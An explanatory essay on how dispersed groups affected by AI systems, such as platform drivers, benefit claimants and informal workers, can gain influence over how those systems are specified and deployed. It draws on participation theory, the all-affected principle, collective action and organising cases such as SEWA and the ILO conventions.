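# How dispersed groups can influence how AI systems are built and deployed

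## Dispersed groups and the decisions made about AI systems

Many people are affected by an AI system but have no recognised way to influence the organisation that built it or runs it. One of them is Susan, who drives for several platform companies in Nairobi. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, she said a trip now pays her less than half of what it did when she started in 2016. "They don't tell us," she said of the companies. "They just change it." Her work is subject to algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to allocate, price, monitor or end a person's work. The World Bank estimates that as many as 435 million people earn income through some kind of labour platform.

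Platforms generally point workers like Susan to a help desk. Graeme, a bicycle courier in Scotland, tried to tell his platform that he could not safely carry an order of unprotected hot coffee, but got no response. When riders around Delhi for Blinkit, an Indian grocery-delivery company, struck over a new pay structure, the company told ThePrint that its support team normally replied in under a minute. A fast reply can help a rider with a missing payment, but help-desk staff do not write the pay formula. Someone else at Blinkit could change it, and nearly two weeks into the dispute the company issued a new rate card that largely restored the old rates, The Morning Context reported.

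Susan lacks a counterpart, a party that can grant what a group asks for and that an agreement can bind. Finding one can be hard even for a single, urgent request. After two passengers took a Beirut driver's car at knifepoint in October 2024, the police told the driver that Uber had to file a complaint first, Uber told him that the police had to contact Uber first, and nothing happened.

### Dispersed groups and informal workers

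A dispersed affected group is made up of people who are affected by the same system but share no workplace, contract or representative body. Platform drivers are one example. Each has a separate agreement with the company, accepted alone on a phone. Agnes, another Nairobi driver, told Human Rights Watch that "you just tick" to confirm that you have read the terms. Other examples are benefit claimants whose files go through the same scoring software and artists whose pictures were used to train the same image model.

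Employees differ from such groups because they share an employer, and in most countries they may form a union and bargain with that employer. These rights are poorly upheld. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* scores global compliance with the rights to organise and bargain from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The score was 4.83 in 2024, 6.4 per cent worse than in 2015. Still, an employee with a complaint about a scheduling system at least knows whose system it is and which manager to approach.

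Consumers can switch to another company, and platform workers sometimes can too. More than a thousand Blinkit riders reportedly joined rival companies during the strike. But leaving works only when there is a better alternative. People claiming benefits have only one agency to deal with, and an artist who objects to a finished model cannot undo the use of their work to train it.

Voters have representatives who need their support, but drivers spread thinly over many constituencies seldom decide a seat in any of them, and a courier from Nepal who works in Dubai has no vote there. The company may also have its headquarters in another country. The same person can still be an employee, a consumer and a voter. People belong to a dispersed group in relation to a particular system, and what matters is whether any of their other roles gives them influence over that system.

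Informal workers, whose work labour law and social insurance do not cover in law or in practice, have faced the same difficulty for much longer. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, defines the informal economy in its Recommendation 204 as economic activities that formal arrangements do not cover, or cover insufficiently, in law or in practice. ILAW Network and WIEGO, in *Applying International Labour Standards to the Informal Economy* (2024), point out that the word "activities" shifts the focus away from the employment relationship. The definition therefore covers both a street trader with no boss and a labourer whose boss ignores the law.

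Registered firms can also employ people informally, according to WIEGO, a research and advocacy network on informal employment. WIEGO also describes a category called the dependent contractor, which the international conference that sets standards for labour statistics created in 2018. It is for people who are not on an employer's payroll but do not control what their work is or how it is organised. The category includes homeworkers who sew to an intermediary's specifications and a newer group, people who get their tasks through an app. Whether a dependent contractor counts as informal depends on registration and on whether the person has legal protection in practice.

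Most of the world's employed people work informally, according to the ILO's figures. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) puts the share at 57.9 per cent in 2025, slightly above the 57.4 per cent of 2015. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the ILO expects about 2.1 billion people to be in informal employment in 2026. The share ranges from 8.1 per cent in Northern America and Europe to 87.6 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

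Many informal workers belong to dispersed groups, but the two categories don't fully overlap. An illustrator with a salaried job and a pension is not an informal worker, but she may belong to a dispersed group because of what a developer did with her drawings. Traders in one market who have an association are informal workers, but they already have a body that represents them. Informal workers are a useful example because some of them gained institutions without first having an employer. These include statutory boards with seats for workers, the people who pay for their work, and the state.

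### Where someone can change an AI system

People who want to influence an AI system need to know which of the many decisions behind it they want to change. Some of these decisions make up the specification, which is what the system is told or trained to do, including its goals, rules, data, labels and measures of success. Others are deployment decisions, which are an organisation's choices about whether, where, on whom and with what settings to use the system, and whether to withdraw it. In the table, purpose, data and labels, written rules and evaluation belong to specification, while purchase, settings and withdrawal belong to deployment.

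| Point | What someone decides there | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for and what counts as success | Managers of the company or agency that commissions it |
| Data and labels | Which records the model learns from, and how labellers must sort them | The developer's engineers |
| Written rules | The pay formula, the test for a benefit, the guidance on how a chatbot should answer | The developer's or operator's policy staff; for benefits, lawmakers too |
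| Evaluation | Which errors to look for and how many to accept | The developer, or a tester it hires |
| Purchase | Whether to buy the system, and on what terms | The buyer's managers or procurement officials |
| Settings | Prices, thresholds, and the places and people the system covers | The operator |
| Withdrawal | Whether to restrict the system or switch it off | The operator or developer; now and then a regulator, court or legislature |

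The list is shorter in Susan's case because a platform company that builds and runs its own software makes almost all of these decisions, and there may be no purchase. Control over a benefits system is usually more divided. Suppose an agency buys a fraud-scoring tool from a vendor. The vendor controls most of the specification, the agency sets the score that triggers an investigation, and a claimant who complains to either may be told that the other is responsible.

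The first decision about an AI system is its purpose, which constrains all the others. Several Indian companies promised customers delivery within ten minutes, and Ravi, a rider in Delhi, told Human Rights Watch that late deliveries led to lost incentives and fines. No change to the routing software would have helped him much while the companies kept that promise. In January 2026, after nationwide protests by platform workers, the Indian government moved to restrict such guarantees. This is an unusual case of an outside party changing the goal of a system already in use.

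The people who produce and label data for AI systems have little control over how it is used. Drivers generate location records and ratings all day but do not decide what a company trains on them. Labellers, some of whom work from home, sort the examples a model learns from by following instructions someone else wrote, much as a homeworker sews to a pattern.

Most of the daily trouble comes from settings, because an operator can change them overnight without building anything new. Arjun, a delivery worker in Edinburgh, said that if he turns down an order at £3, the rider standing next to him may get it for £3.50 or £4. Krishnan (2026) reports in *India's gig economy* that Raju Kumar, a Zomato food-delivery rider in New Delhi, lost access to his account for a week over what he described as an algorithmic issue and could not pay his rent. Settings are also hard to see from outside. Human Rights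 Watch (2025) interviewed 95 platform workers in Texas and 12 other US states, surveyed 127 in Texas, and concluded that workers cannot fully understand how companies assign their work or calculate their pay, which makes decisions very difficult to challenge.

Efforts to involve the public tend to come early in an AI system's life. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, observes that most projects involve communities during design, data collection and model development. Once the system is running, control returns to those who built or commissioned it. The essay draws on its author's fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) adds that people in the design phase can hardly judge a system's effects, since these often appear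 only after long use. Organisers therefore ask for opinions when participants know least about those effects. Starting early is still useful because a system's purpose is easier to change before anyone has built around it, but an early workshop doesn't protect people if the system is used in a new setting three years later.

### From being informed to holding a veto

Access to a decision can range from reading a notice about it to stopping it. The standard scale for grading this access comes from *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, and she took her examples from that programme, urban renewal and the federal anti-poverty programme. Officials in all three praised participation, but she argued that they staged it and kept the decisions for themselves.

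One meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, shows what she meant. Officials called together some 300 residents over a funding proposal that residents had not helped to draft. When the audience objected, the official in charge asked for a show of hands from those in favour of each component, such as a health clinic. No resident moderated the meeting or sat on the stage.

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation because officials engineer support or treat the residents themselves as the problem. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism because residents may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power.

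For comparing ways to influence AI systems, a shorter scale will do: being informed, being consulted, holding a vote and holding a veto.

Being informed means learning what a system does and how it affects you. The International Labour Conference adopted the ILO's Convention No. 193 on platform work in June 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), it requires companies to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work, and it lets workers request a written explanation and a review of serious adverse decisions, such as a suspension. In a country that ratifies the treaty, Susan could learn more about how the system affects her and also contest serious decisions against her. The company would still write the formula, unless drivers won a say in it through collective bargaining, which the treaty also protects.

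Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping the power to decide. It can still do good. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education to protect them from overpriced local shops. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the value of consultation depends on what the people consulted know. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, and Arnstein suspected that they would have answered differently if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was an option.

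A vote is harder to place on her ladder, because the same act of voting carries more or less power depending on how many seats the group holds. She called it placation when officials put a few hand-picked poor people on a board and kept the majority. After residents in New Haven demanded control, their neighbourhood corporation obtained 11 of the 21 seats on the Model Cities board, which she counted as delegated power.

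A group with too few seats to win a vote can still have influence if it holds a veto. In Philadelphia, residents rejected a weak advisory role and rewrote the participation section of the city's grant application, which the city then submitted word for word. Their organisation, the Area Wide Council, got five of eleven seats, so the other members could outvote it. However, the city's Model Cities agency could not send a plan to the city council until the Area Wide Council had reviewed it and the two had negotiated their differences. The residents could therefore hold up a plan, but federal law left final approval with the city council.

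A binding say is a vote, veto or enforceable agreement that the decision-maker cannot set aside alone. A permanent minority on a board does not have one. Very little participation in AI reaches this level. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* and the OECD essay both refer to a review of 80 participatory AI projects. According to the essay, most of these projects consulted particular communities about narrow details of implementation. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise describes users as informed or consulted at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also counts user surveys and transparency reports as informing or consultation when no enforceable right comes with them. The exceptions include communities that have governed their own data and decided whether to use AI at all.

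Arnstein named several limits of the ladder. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She also listed arguments against community control, such as higher cost, fragmented public services and openings for opportunists within the community, and said that nobody should take them lightly. A higher rung is therefore not always better. Giving a veto to an unrepresentative committee could leave the people it claims to serve worse off than an honest survey would.

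The amount of power is therefore only one thing to ask about. Arnstein thought partnership works best when citizen leaders answer to an organised base, and when the group can pay them for their time and hire and fire its own experts. Together with the need for a counterpart, her conditions suggest four questions about any mechanism: who speaks, to which counterpart, with what power, and who pays? Blinkit's help desk does badly on most of them. Each rider speaks alone, to staff who do not set the rates, and can only ask, although the company does pay for the service.

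Funding is the question people most easily overlook. In Philadelphia, the Area Wide Council received more than $20,000 a month, from which it paid organisers and planners and gave citizen leaders $7 a meeting. In Malawi, a research team is building a crisis-reporting system under community councils. Travel, translation and compensation for participants there cost more than typical AI development budgets allow, according to the OECD essay. Somebody has to cover such costs for as long as the system runs, and where the money comes from matters as much as the amount. The Area Wide Council, for example, was funded through a contract with the city agency whose plans it had the power to block.

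## Who counts as affected, and who may speak for them

Dispersed affected groups seldom have a binding say over the AI systems that shape their lives. Whether this wrongs them depends on an argument with four steps:

1. People whose interests a decision significantly affects have a claim to influence it.
2. Specifications and deployment decisions affect many people in this way.
3. Existing channels, such as elections, regulators and company help desks, do not carry these people's claims to those who decide.
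4. Those who make or oversee the decisions therefore owe them new channels.

Few people dispute that AI systems have such effects. *The Right to AI* mentions access to loans, recommendations of political content and university admissions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat everyone affected as a stakeholder, which can mean the public at large. It is harder to settle whether being affected by AI systems gives someone a claim to influence over them, and whether legislatures and regulators already meet that claim.

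### The all-affected principle

In political theory, the all-affected principle is the idea that people should be able to influence the decisions that affect them. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to Justinian's Roman law code, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw how widely it might apply. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

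Robert Goodin found a deeper problem in his 2007 paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Often, nobody can say whom a decision affects until someone has made it. Suppose a delivery company can afford to raise riders' pay in either the north or the south of a city. Only the riders in the area it chooses will see their pay change, so a company that must consult only those actually affected can't know whom to ask beforehand. The natural fix is to include everyone the decision could affect, which here means the riders in both areas. But the company could also have spent the money on something else, perhaps in another country, so the group keeps growing. Goodin accepted this result, writing that in principle the argument supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", wherever in the world they live.

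Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, considers Goodin's reading of the principle the only coherent one, but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. The principle was meant to draw a boundary around a decision-making group, and on Goodin's reading there is no boundary. Goodin suggested looking for the closest workable approximation, but Lagerspetz replies that there is no agreed measure of closeness. If the whole world cannot decide something, it does not follow that a country should decide it rather than a town. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) rejects Goodin's starting point and defends the narrower version, in which only actual effects count.

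In practice, the affected group stops growing once someone has fixed the list of options. If the company is considering only two rate rises, those affected are mainly the riders of one city. But whoever writes the list also decides who counts. A company that never considers withdrawing a system leaves out the people who would benefit from its withdrawal. Fung and Gray note that several theorists want the principle to cover this power to set the options as well as explicit decisions. This is a good reason to seek influence over an AI system's purpose as well as its settings.

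Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, but a million others may vote on it too. Goodin answered that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz objects that real voters act on trivial interests, mistakes and prejudice. A national referendum on how a benefits agency scores claims for fraud could leave claimants in much the same position as the thousand.

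### Decisions that belong to someone else

The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle with an example about marriage, which Stilz quotes and develops in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*. Four men propose to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries, because the decision is hers by right.

Mark Warren, in *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, limits the principle to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Stilz replies that marrying the person you love is surely such an interest, so a woman's suitors would still get a say in whom she marries. Giving her the largest vote and each suitor a small one doesn't solve the problem, because the suitors should have no vote at all.

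Stilz extends the point to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If they could all vote on admissions, they would probably admit themselves, and the university could no longer do its work. She thinks Harvard may decide without them, within the limits of justice. It may not, for example, reject people for their race, and it must take outsiders' interests into account.

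A lender or an AI developer could make the same defence. It is fairly strong when a company is choosing what product to make. It is weaker when a platform's pay formula governs someone else's working day, and weaker still for a benefits agency, which exists to serve the public.

Stilz also doubts that affected people always need a vote. She imagines Peruvian factories whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If some 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, and nearly all the Peruvians wanted to protect factory jobs, the Bolivians would lose. A regulatory commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might treat them more fairly. But she is clear that such arrangements don't give people a binding say, since a kind monarch can also listen to his subjects and allow them advocates while keeping all the power.

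A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a claim only to people who are subject to an authority's rules. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be allowed to enter the legislature. Benefit claimants pass this test easily. A platform driver passes only if the company's terms count as something like law. An artist whose pictures trained a model probably fails, because the developer imposed no rules on her.

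The principle is therefore narrower for AI, but it still applies across national borders. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Under the all-subjected principle, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects their interests, which include much more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake. They argue that proportional power shows people more respect than equal votes do when stakes are very unequal, and that it gives people more control over their own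 lives.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) measure how person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be a concave function, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In a vote between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

|f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|.

If everyone votes according to their interests, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) over all voters exceeds the sum of f(I<sub>i</sub>(y)), because the votes for x add up to the total gains from choosing x and the votes for y add up to the total losses.

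For example, suppose 1,000 customers and 100 riders vote on fines for late deliveries. Each customer would gain 1 unit from the fines and each rider would lose 20. For simplicity, f leaves these numbers unchanged. The fines pass by 1,000 to 100 if votes are equal, but fail by 2,000 to 1,000 if votes are weighted.

One objection is that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best option and would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option they prefer. But someone still has to estimate the stakes, and the operator of an AI system usually has both the best data and a reason to understate them.

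Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss Goodin and Tanasoca's alternative, which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A driver could use most of hers on the pay formula, and nobody else would have to measure her stake. But people with a lot at stake in many decisions would have to spread their votes thinly.

Fung and Gray summarise Thomas Christiano's argument that in markets, the side with more to lose in a bargain usually has less power because its alternatives are worse. A restaurant can manage for a while without one worker, but a worker who loses the job may not be able to pay the rent.

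These objections leave the all-affected principle too vague to settle who gets a vote. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use for it, as a tripwire. When a decision harms the important interests of people who have no way to influence it, someone should investigate. The remedy may be a vote, a right of appeal, or a ban on unfair treatment. In this form, the argument for giving affected people a say holds up reasonably well.

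### Whether legislatures and regulators are enough

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that broad public participation in AI decisions duplicates existing governance structures, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral blind spots. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Elected governments can change AI systems, as India did when it moved to restrict ten-minute delivery promises. A legislature can also bind companies that would ignore a panel of volunteers. In *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann and colleagues accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they consider eight of the sceptical arguments against it to be misconceptions.

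*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to think that existing institutions fall short. Anthropic has published a long document, which it calls a constitution, on how its model Claude should think and behave. The paper credits the company with being open about its intentions but argues that no democratic body has the authority to determine such principles. This seems a little too strong, since a legislature could pass a law on the subject. But legislatures rarely deal with decisions this detailed, and a company can change its platform's settings many times before a parliament debates them.

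The claim that existing channels fail is therefore true of only some decisions. It is most plausible where the people affected live outside the company's home country, or where no official has the job of checking a particular setting. Himmelreich's proposal also allows for some new channels. For example, giving claimants a formal role in a benefits agency's decisions would make the administration more democratic.

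### Who may speak for a group

Most people have no time to attend meetings about every system that affects them, so someone has to speak for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which distinguishes several things that people mean by the word. Three of them are especially useful here:

- **Authorisation** is the process by which a representative gets the position, such as an election.
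- **Accountability** is the ability of the people represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or at least to get a response.
- **Resemblance**, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation, means that the representative shares the group's characteristics, interests or experiences.

A representative can be accountable to a group without resembling its members, or the reverse. Union members can elect and remove the official who sits on a board for them, even if she has not done their job for years. A panel that an AI company recruits to match the population resembles the public, but the public cannot dismiss it.

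Many spokespeople have no formal authority. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative by treating them as one. If journalists and officials keep asking one outspoken courier what couriers want, he starts to represent them in practice, though he may not know it or want the role. Michael Saward goes further, arguing that representatives partly create the groups they speak for by making claims that an audience then accepts. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Thomas Fossen describes the resulting problem that unelected representatives who create their own constituency escape the checks elections are supposed to provide.

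Well-meaning organisations can still harm the people they try to help. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation supported HIV treatment in Botswana with about $100 million. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics blame the higher pay for AIDS work, which drew health workers away from primary care. People in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the programme. An advocacy group that speaks for home-based data labellers could make a similar mistake, especially if the labellers cannot withdraw its funding and it answers to its donors instead.

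A rule against self-appointed spokespeople would silence most dispersed groups. Before a group has members or meetings, it has no way to authorise anyone, so its first organiser has to act without authorisation. It is more sensible to accept self-appointed spokespeople at the start and ask whether the people they speak for can later correct or replace them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a lender's app refuses a market trader a loan because of a score from a model she has never heard of. The refusal clearly affects her, but she is in much the same position as Harvard's rejected applicants. If everyone the lender turned down could vote on its decisions, they would have reason to approve their own loans, and the lender might soon run out of money to lend.

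Her claim to influence the rules is stronger. If the model rates applicants without payslips as riskier, it will put every trader who earns cash at a disadvantage, including many who would repay. A traders' association could raise this with the lender. Its officers know how market incomes work, and its members can vote them out. However, members who already get loans may like the model as it is, and the trader may not belong to the association. She also needs to learn that the model exists. Only the lender has a list of the people it refused, so those people cannot find one another without its help.

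A woman might appear in the background of a street photograph that a developer used as training data. *The Right to AI* treats people's role in producing data as one reason to give them a say. Bachmann and colleagues add that people who contribute location data or online reviews often do not see them as valuable, and typically get neither payment nor influence. The woman did even less than these contributors, since someone else took the picture.

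Her stake depends on the decision, which is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options. She may have almost no stake in how labellers sort pictures of traffic, but a large one in whether the model can produce recognisable images of her face. The decision about her face is arguably hers, as Nozick's example suggests, and other people should not be able to outvote her. A photographers' association would represent her poorly, because photographers may want payment for pictures that she wants removed. If she were a child, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give her share of power to the trustee most likely to take proper account of her interests.

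Suppose a platform agrees to negotiate with its couriers, who disagree about what to ask for. One third rank a higher base rate first, extra pay for distance second and a limit on new sign-ups third. Another third prefer distance pay, then the limit, then the base rate. The rest prefer the limit, then the base rate, then distance pay. Different majorities therefore prefer the base rate to distance pay, distance pay to the limit, and the limit to the base rate. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it means that whoever chooses the order of the pairwise votes can choose the winner. Weighting votes by stakes would avoid the cycle only if the couriers could agree on how much each had at stake.

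So when a spokesperson announces "what couriers want", the claim may reflect little more than the order in which votes were taken. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati sees disagreement among constituents as a vital part of democratic politics, and expects representatives to address their different views. That is easier when the main factions have their own representatives. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, say that designers of child-welfare systems should involve caseworkers, foster families and young people in care. A caseworker may want more discretion over a placement that a teenager wants to challenge, and one representative could not speak for both of them.

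## Organising without an employer

Even a group with a strong claim to influence an AI system must organise before it can use that claim. Someone has to find the other members, raise money and attend negotiations, and everyone affected has a reason to leave this work to others.

### Why large groups often stay unorganised

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory on the problem of free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Much of what a group wants goes to all its members, whether or not they helped to get it. If a drivers' campaign wins higher pay, drivers who never came to a meeting get the rise too. Each driver can therefore free-ride by saving the effort and hoping that the others succeed.

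Suppose 10,000 drivers could win a pay rise worth $200 a year to each of them, and joining the campaign costs a driver $20 in dues and lost time. Each driver who joins raises the chance of success by one in 10,000, so if everyone joins, success is certain and each driver gets $200 for $20. But one driver who joins adds only a ten-thousandth of $200, or two cents, to her own expected pay. If she thinks only about money, she won't join, and if all the drivers think that way, there is no campaign.

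More generally, joining is worthwhile for a person when

pV + s > c,

where V is what she gains if the group succeeds, p is how much her joining raises the chance of success, c is what joining costs her, and s is the value to her of anything that only members receive. In a large group p is tiny, so pV almost disappears. A small group has no such difficulty. If two companies would share the $2 million cost of the pay rise equally, each stands to lose $1 million, and either would spend $100,000 on lobbyists to stop it without waiting for the other.

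Olson's remedy was to increase s by reserving some benefits for members. If the drivers' association also offers accident cover worth $25 to a driver, she gets $25.02 for her $20, and the association can use its members' dues to campaign on pay. Olson pointed to the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with medical journals and help defending malpractice suits. Compulsory membership has the same effect because it penalises those who stay out.

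The theory is too pessimistic about people, who also join out of anger or loyalty, or because their friends have joined. Strikes by platform riders would be hard to explain otherwise. The theory also leaves open how an association can pay for accident cover before it has many members to fund it.

### A union whose members had no employer

In 1971, women who carried cloth on their heads for merchants in the Indian city of Ahmedabad took a complaint about their pay to Ela Bhatt. She was a lawyer who ran the women's section of the Textile Labour Association, a large union of mill workers. Women who sold old clothes in the street also came to her with complaints about moneylenders and the police. Together they founded the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA) and applied to register it as a trade union.

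Labour department officials refused to register SEWA, saying that its members had no recognised employer and so the union would have nobody to struggle against. SEWA answered that a union exists to unite workers and does not need an opponent. India's Trade Unions Act of 1926 gave this answer some support, since it defines a union partly by its purpose of regulating relations "between workmen and workmen". The department registered SEWA in April 1972. Porters in Pune's markets had had their own union, the Hamal Panchayat, since the 1950s, but SEWA wanted to unite women from many trades, including some who worked at home and rarely met.

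The officials were partly right, however, because a union with no employer still needs someone to negotiate with. SEWA found a different counterpart for each trade. It negotiated with merchants over the cloth carriers' rates, with the city and its police over where vegetable sellers could sit, and with the state government over minimum rates for women who rolled cigarettes at home.

SEWA also gave its members services they could not easily get elsewhere. Banks had little interest in women who saved a few rupees at a time and often could not sign their names, so in 1974 about 4,000 members put in ten rupees each to start a cooperative bank. SEWA later added insurance, along with cooperatives in which members sold milk, crafts or cleaning services together. These are almost exactly the benefits Olson recommended, since a woman who cared little about the next negotiation might still value her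 savings account.

But the order of events doesn't quite fit his theory, since the union came two years before the bank. The first members joined when SEWA had little to offer besides the campaign, and the Textile Labour Association helped cover the early costs. The Association ended that help in 1981, when it expelled SEWA after Bhatt publicly sided with Dalits, the lowest group in the caste system, during riots over reserved places in medical colleges. By then SEWA could survive on its own. It now reports more than three million members, though it is unclear from the total how many came for the services and how many would turn out for a protest.

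### Turning from employers to the state

In *Informal Labor, Formal Politics, and Dignified Discontent in India* (2013), the sociologist Rina Agarwala examined how common this kind of organising had become. She compared construction workers with people who roll bidis, a cheap Indian cigarette, in the states of Tamil Nadu, Maharashtra and West Bengal. Bidi rollers are mostly women working at home, while construction workers move from site to site, so if both groups did well in one state and badly in another, the cause was probably the state's politics rather than the work. Agarwala drew on about 300 interviews with workers, union leaders and officials.

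She found that these workers had largely stopped making demands of their employers, who could use contractors to avoid responsibility or replace anyone who complained. Instead, the workers organised in neighbourhoods and asked the state for housing, health care and school grants for their children. They presented themselves as citizens whose labour the country needed, and they could offer politicians their votes.

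Their success varied by state. Workers won most in Tamil Nadu, where two parties competed hard for poor voters, and least in West Bengal, where a communist-led coalition had governed since 1977 and could take those voters largely for granted. Agarwala also found that governments with market-friendly economic policies could be receptive, because they wanted a flexible workforce and welfare benefits helped to keep one. The three states differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot prove that party competition made the difference, but it fits her account of how the workers used their votes.

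The strategy has a drawback that matters for AI systems. When the state pays for a worker's clinic, her employer is still free to set her pay and pace of work. School grants don't help a courier whose complaint is about a pay formula. She would have to use her vote to get a law about the formula or a right to bargain over it.

### Informal workers at the ILO

Informal workers have also organised across borders to influence international labour standards. Every country sends four voting delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. The workers' delegate usually comes from a large union confederation, so associations of informal workers have had to persuade unions and governments to take up their case.

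Home-based workers did this first. In 1994, SEWA and groups from several other countries formed a network called HomeNet, which gathered figures on how many people worked at home and lobbied with the help of international unions. In 1996 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention 177, which requires governments to promote equal treatment of homeworkers and other wage earners, including in the right to organise. It covers people who produce goods or services at home to an employer's specification, unless they are independent enough to count as self-employed. Many home-based data labellers could plausibly meet that description.

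Domestic workers took part in the negotiations themselves. Members of the International Domestic Workers' Network travelled to Geneva in 2010 and 2011, some of them in national union delegations, and the conference adopted Convention 189 on domestic work in 2011.

A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. *Social Dialogue for Social Protection* (Sevilla, Alfers and colleagues, 2026) found that in Southeast Asia only the Philippines had ratified Convention 189, and no country had ratified Convention 177. Neither success gave informal workers a permanent place at the conference. In June 2025, as delegates prepared to discuss how people move from informal to formal work, about 40 organisations signed the Global Fairness Initiative's *Joint Statement on Inclusion of Informal Workers in the ILC* (2025). They complained that two billion informal workers had no defined way to take part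 in the ILO's negotiations or in similar talks in their own countries.

The signatories want every country's delegation to include an organisation of informal workers. Since that would mean changing the ILO's constitution, they made three smaller requests for the meantime: an informal worker as an adviser in each delegation, a recognised category of participant with permanent consultative status for one federation, and plans for involving informal workers in the ILO's programmes in each country. These would let informal workers be heard but not vote. The statement describes its backers as worker-led organisations, and many are, including a Liberian traders' union and a Jamaican household workers' group. But the signatories also include Humanity United, an American foundation, so they may not all speak for informal workers.

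### Ways around closed institutions in Southeast Asia

Almost 80 per cent of workers in Southeast Asia are in informal employment. For WIEGO, Sevilla and colleagues surveyed labour officials, reviewed national laws and conducted interviews in Cambodia, Indonesia and the Philippines. They found that union laws are often written for people who have a workplace. Cambodia's law covers only people with a formal employment contract. Cambodia and Thailand require unions to organise around a single employer or type of business, which makes little sense for a waste picker or a street vendor. In Cambodia, a union leader must also be literate and hold an identity card issued by an employer.

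The Philippines is more open. Self-employed people there may form associations, and a law requires councils of workers, employers and officials at every level from city to national. However, seats go to the "most representative" organisations, which in practice means trade unions. Informal workers' associations can send in suggestions but do not vote. In the construction industry's council, the largest employers do not take part. Contractors attend, but Sevilla and colleagues report that nobody can hold them to account for meeting workers' requests. Women on building sites have complained about sexual harassment and a lack of toilets without result.

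Informal workers have done better by starting outside these councils. In 2012 an alliance of transport associations in the Philippines brought together tricycle-taxi drivers, local regulators and the national social security agency. The drivers struggled to pay 330 pesos (about $5.80) at the end of each month, so the agency let them put 11 pesos a day into lockboxes at their terminals. Once a month, officers of the drivers' federation open the boxes, count the money and send it to the agency.

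In Cambodia, IDEA, an association of informal workers, joined a French development organisation and the national social security fund in a pilot scheme for domestic workers and tuk-tuk drivers. Research for the pilot found that workers preferred to pay $2 a month, and IDEA persuaded the fund to charge that amount. More than 200,000 people have since joined the national scheme for self-employed workers that the government launched in 2023, which costs about $3.90 a month, nearly double the pilot's price.

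Both cases concern a benefit that the state already wanted to extend, so neither tested whether workers could win concessions from an unwilling counterpart. Both also depended on outside organisations for money and skills. WIEGO campaigns for informal workers and so is not neutral, but the paper openly acknowledges the limits. In one Indonesian city, for instance, only 30 to 50 per cent of a home-based workers' network could keep up their social security payments. The paper also cites Corkery and von Broembsen, who argue that self-employed workers need collective bargaining because a court can enforce the resulting agreement. Talks of the kind held in Cambodia produce no legally enforceable agreement.

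### When bargaining counts as price-fixing

Self-employed people who bargain together may break competition law. The law generally treats a self-employed person as a business, and businesses that agree on their prices form a cartel. So 200 self-employed couriers who agree not to ride for less than £4 a trip could in principle be fixing prices illegally. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt.

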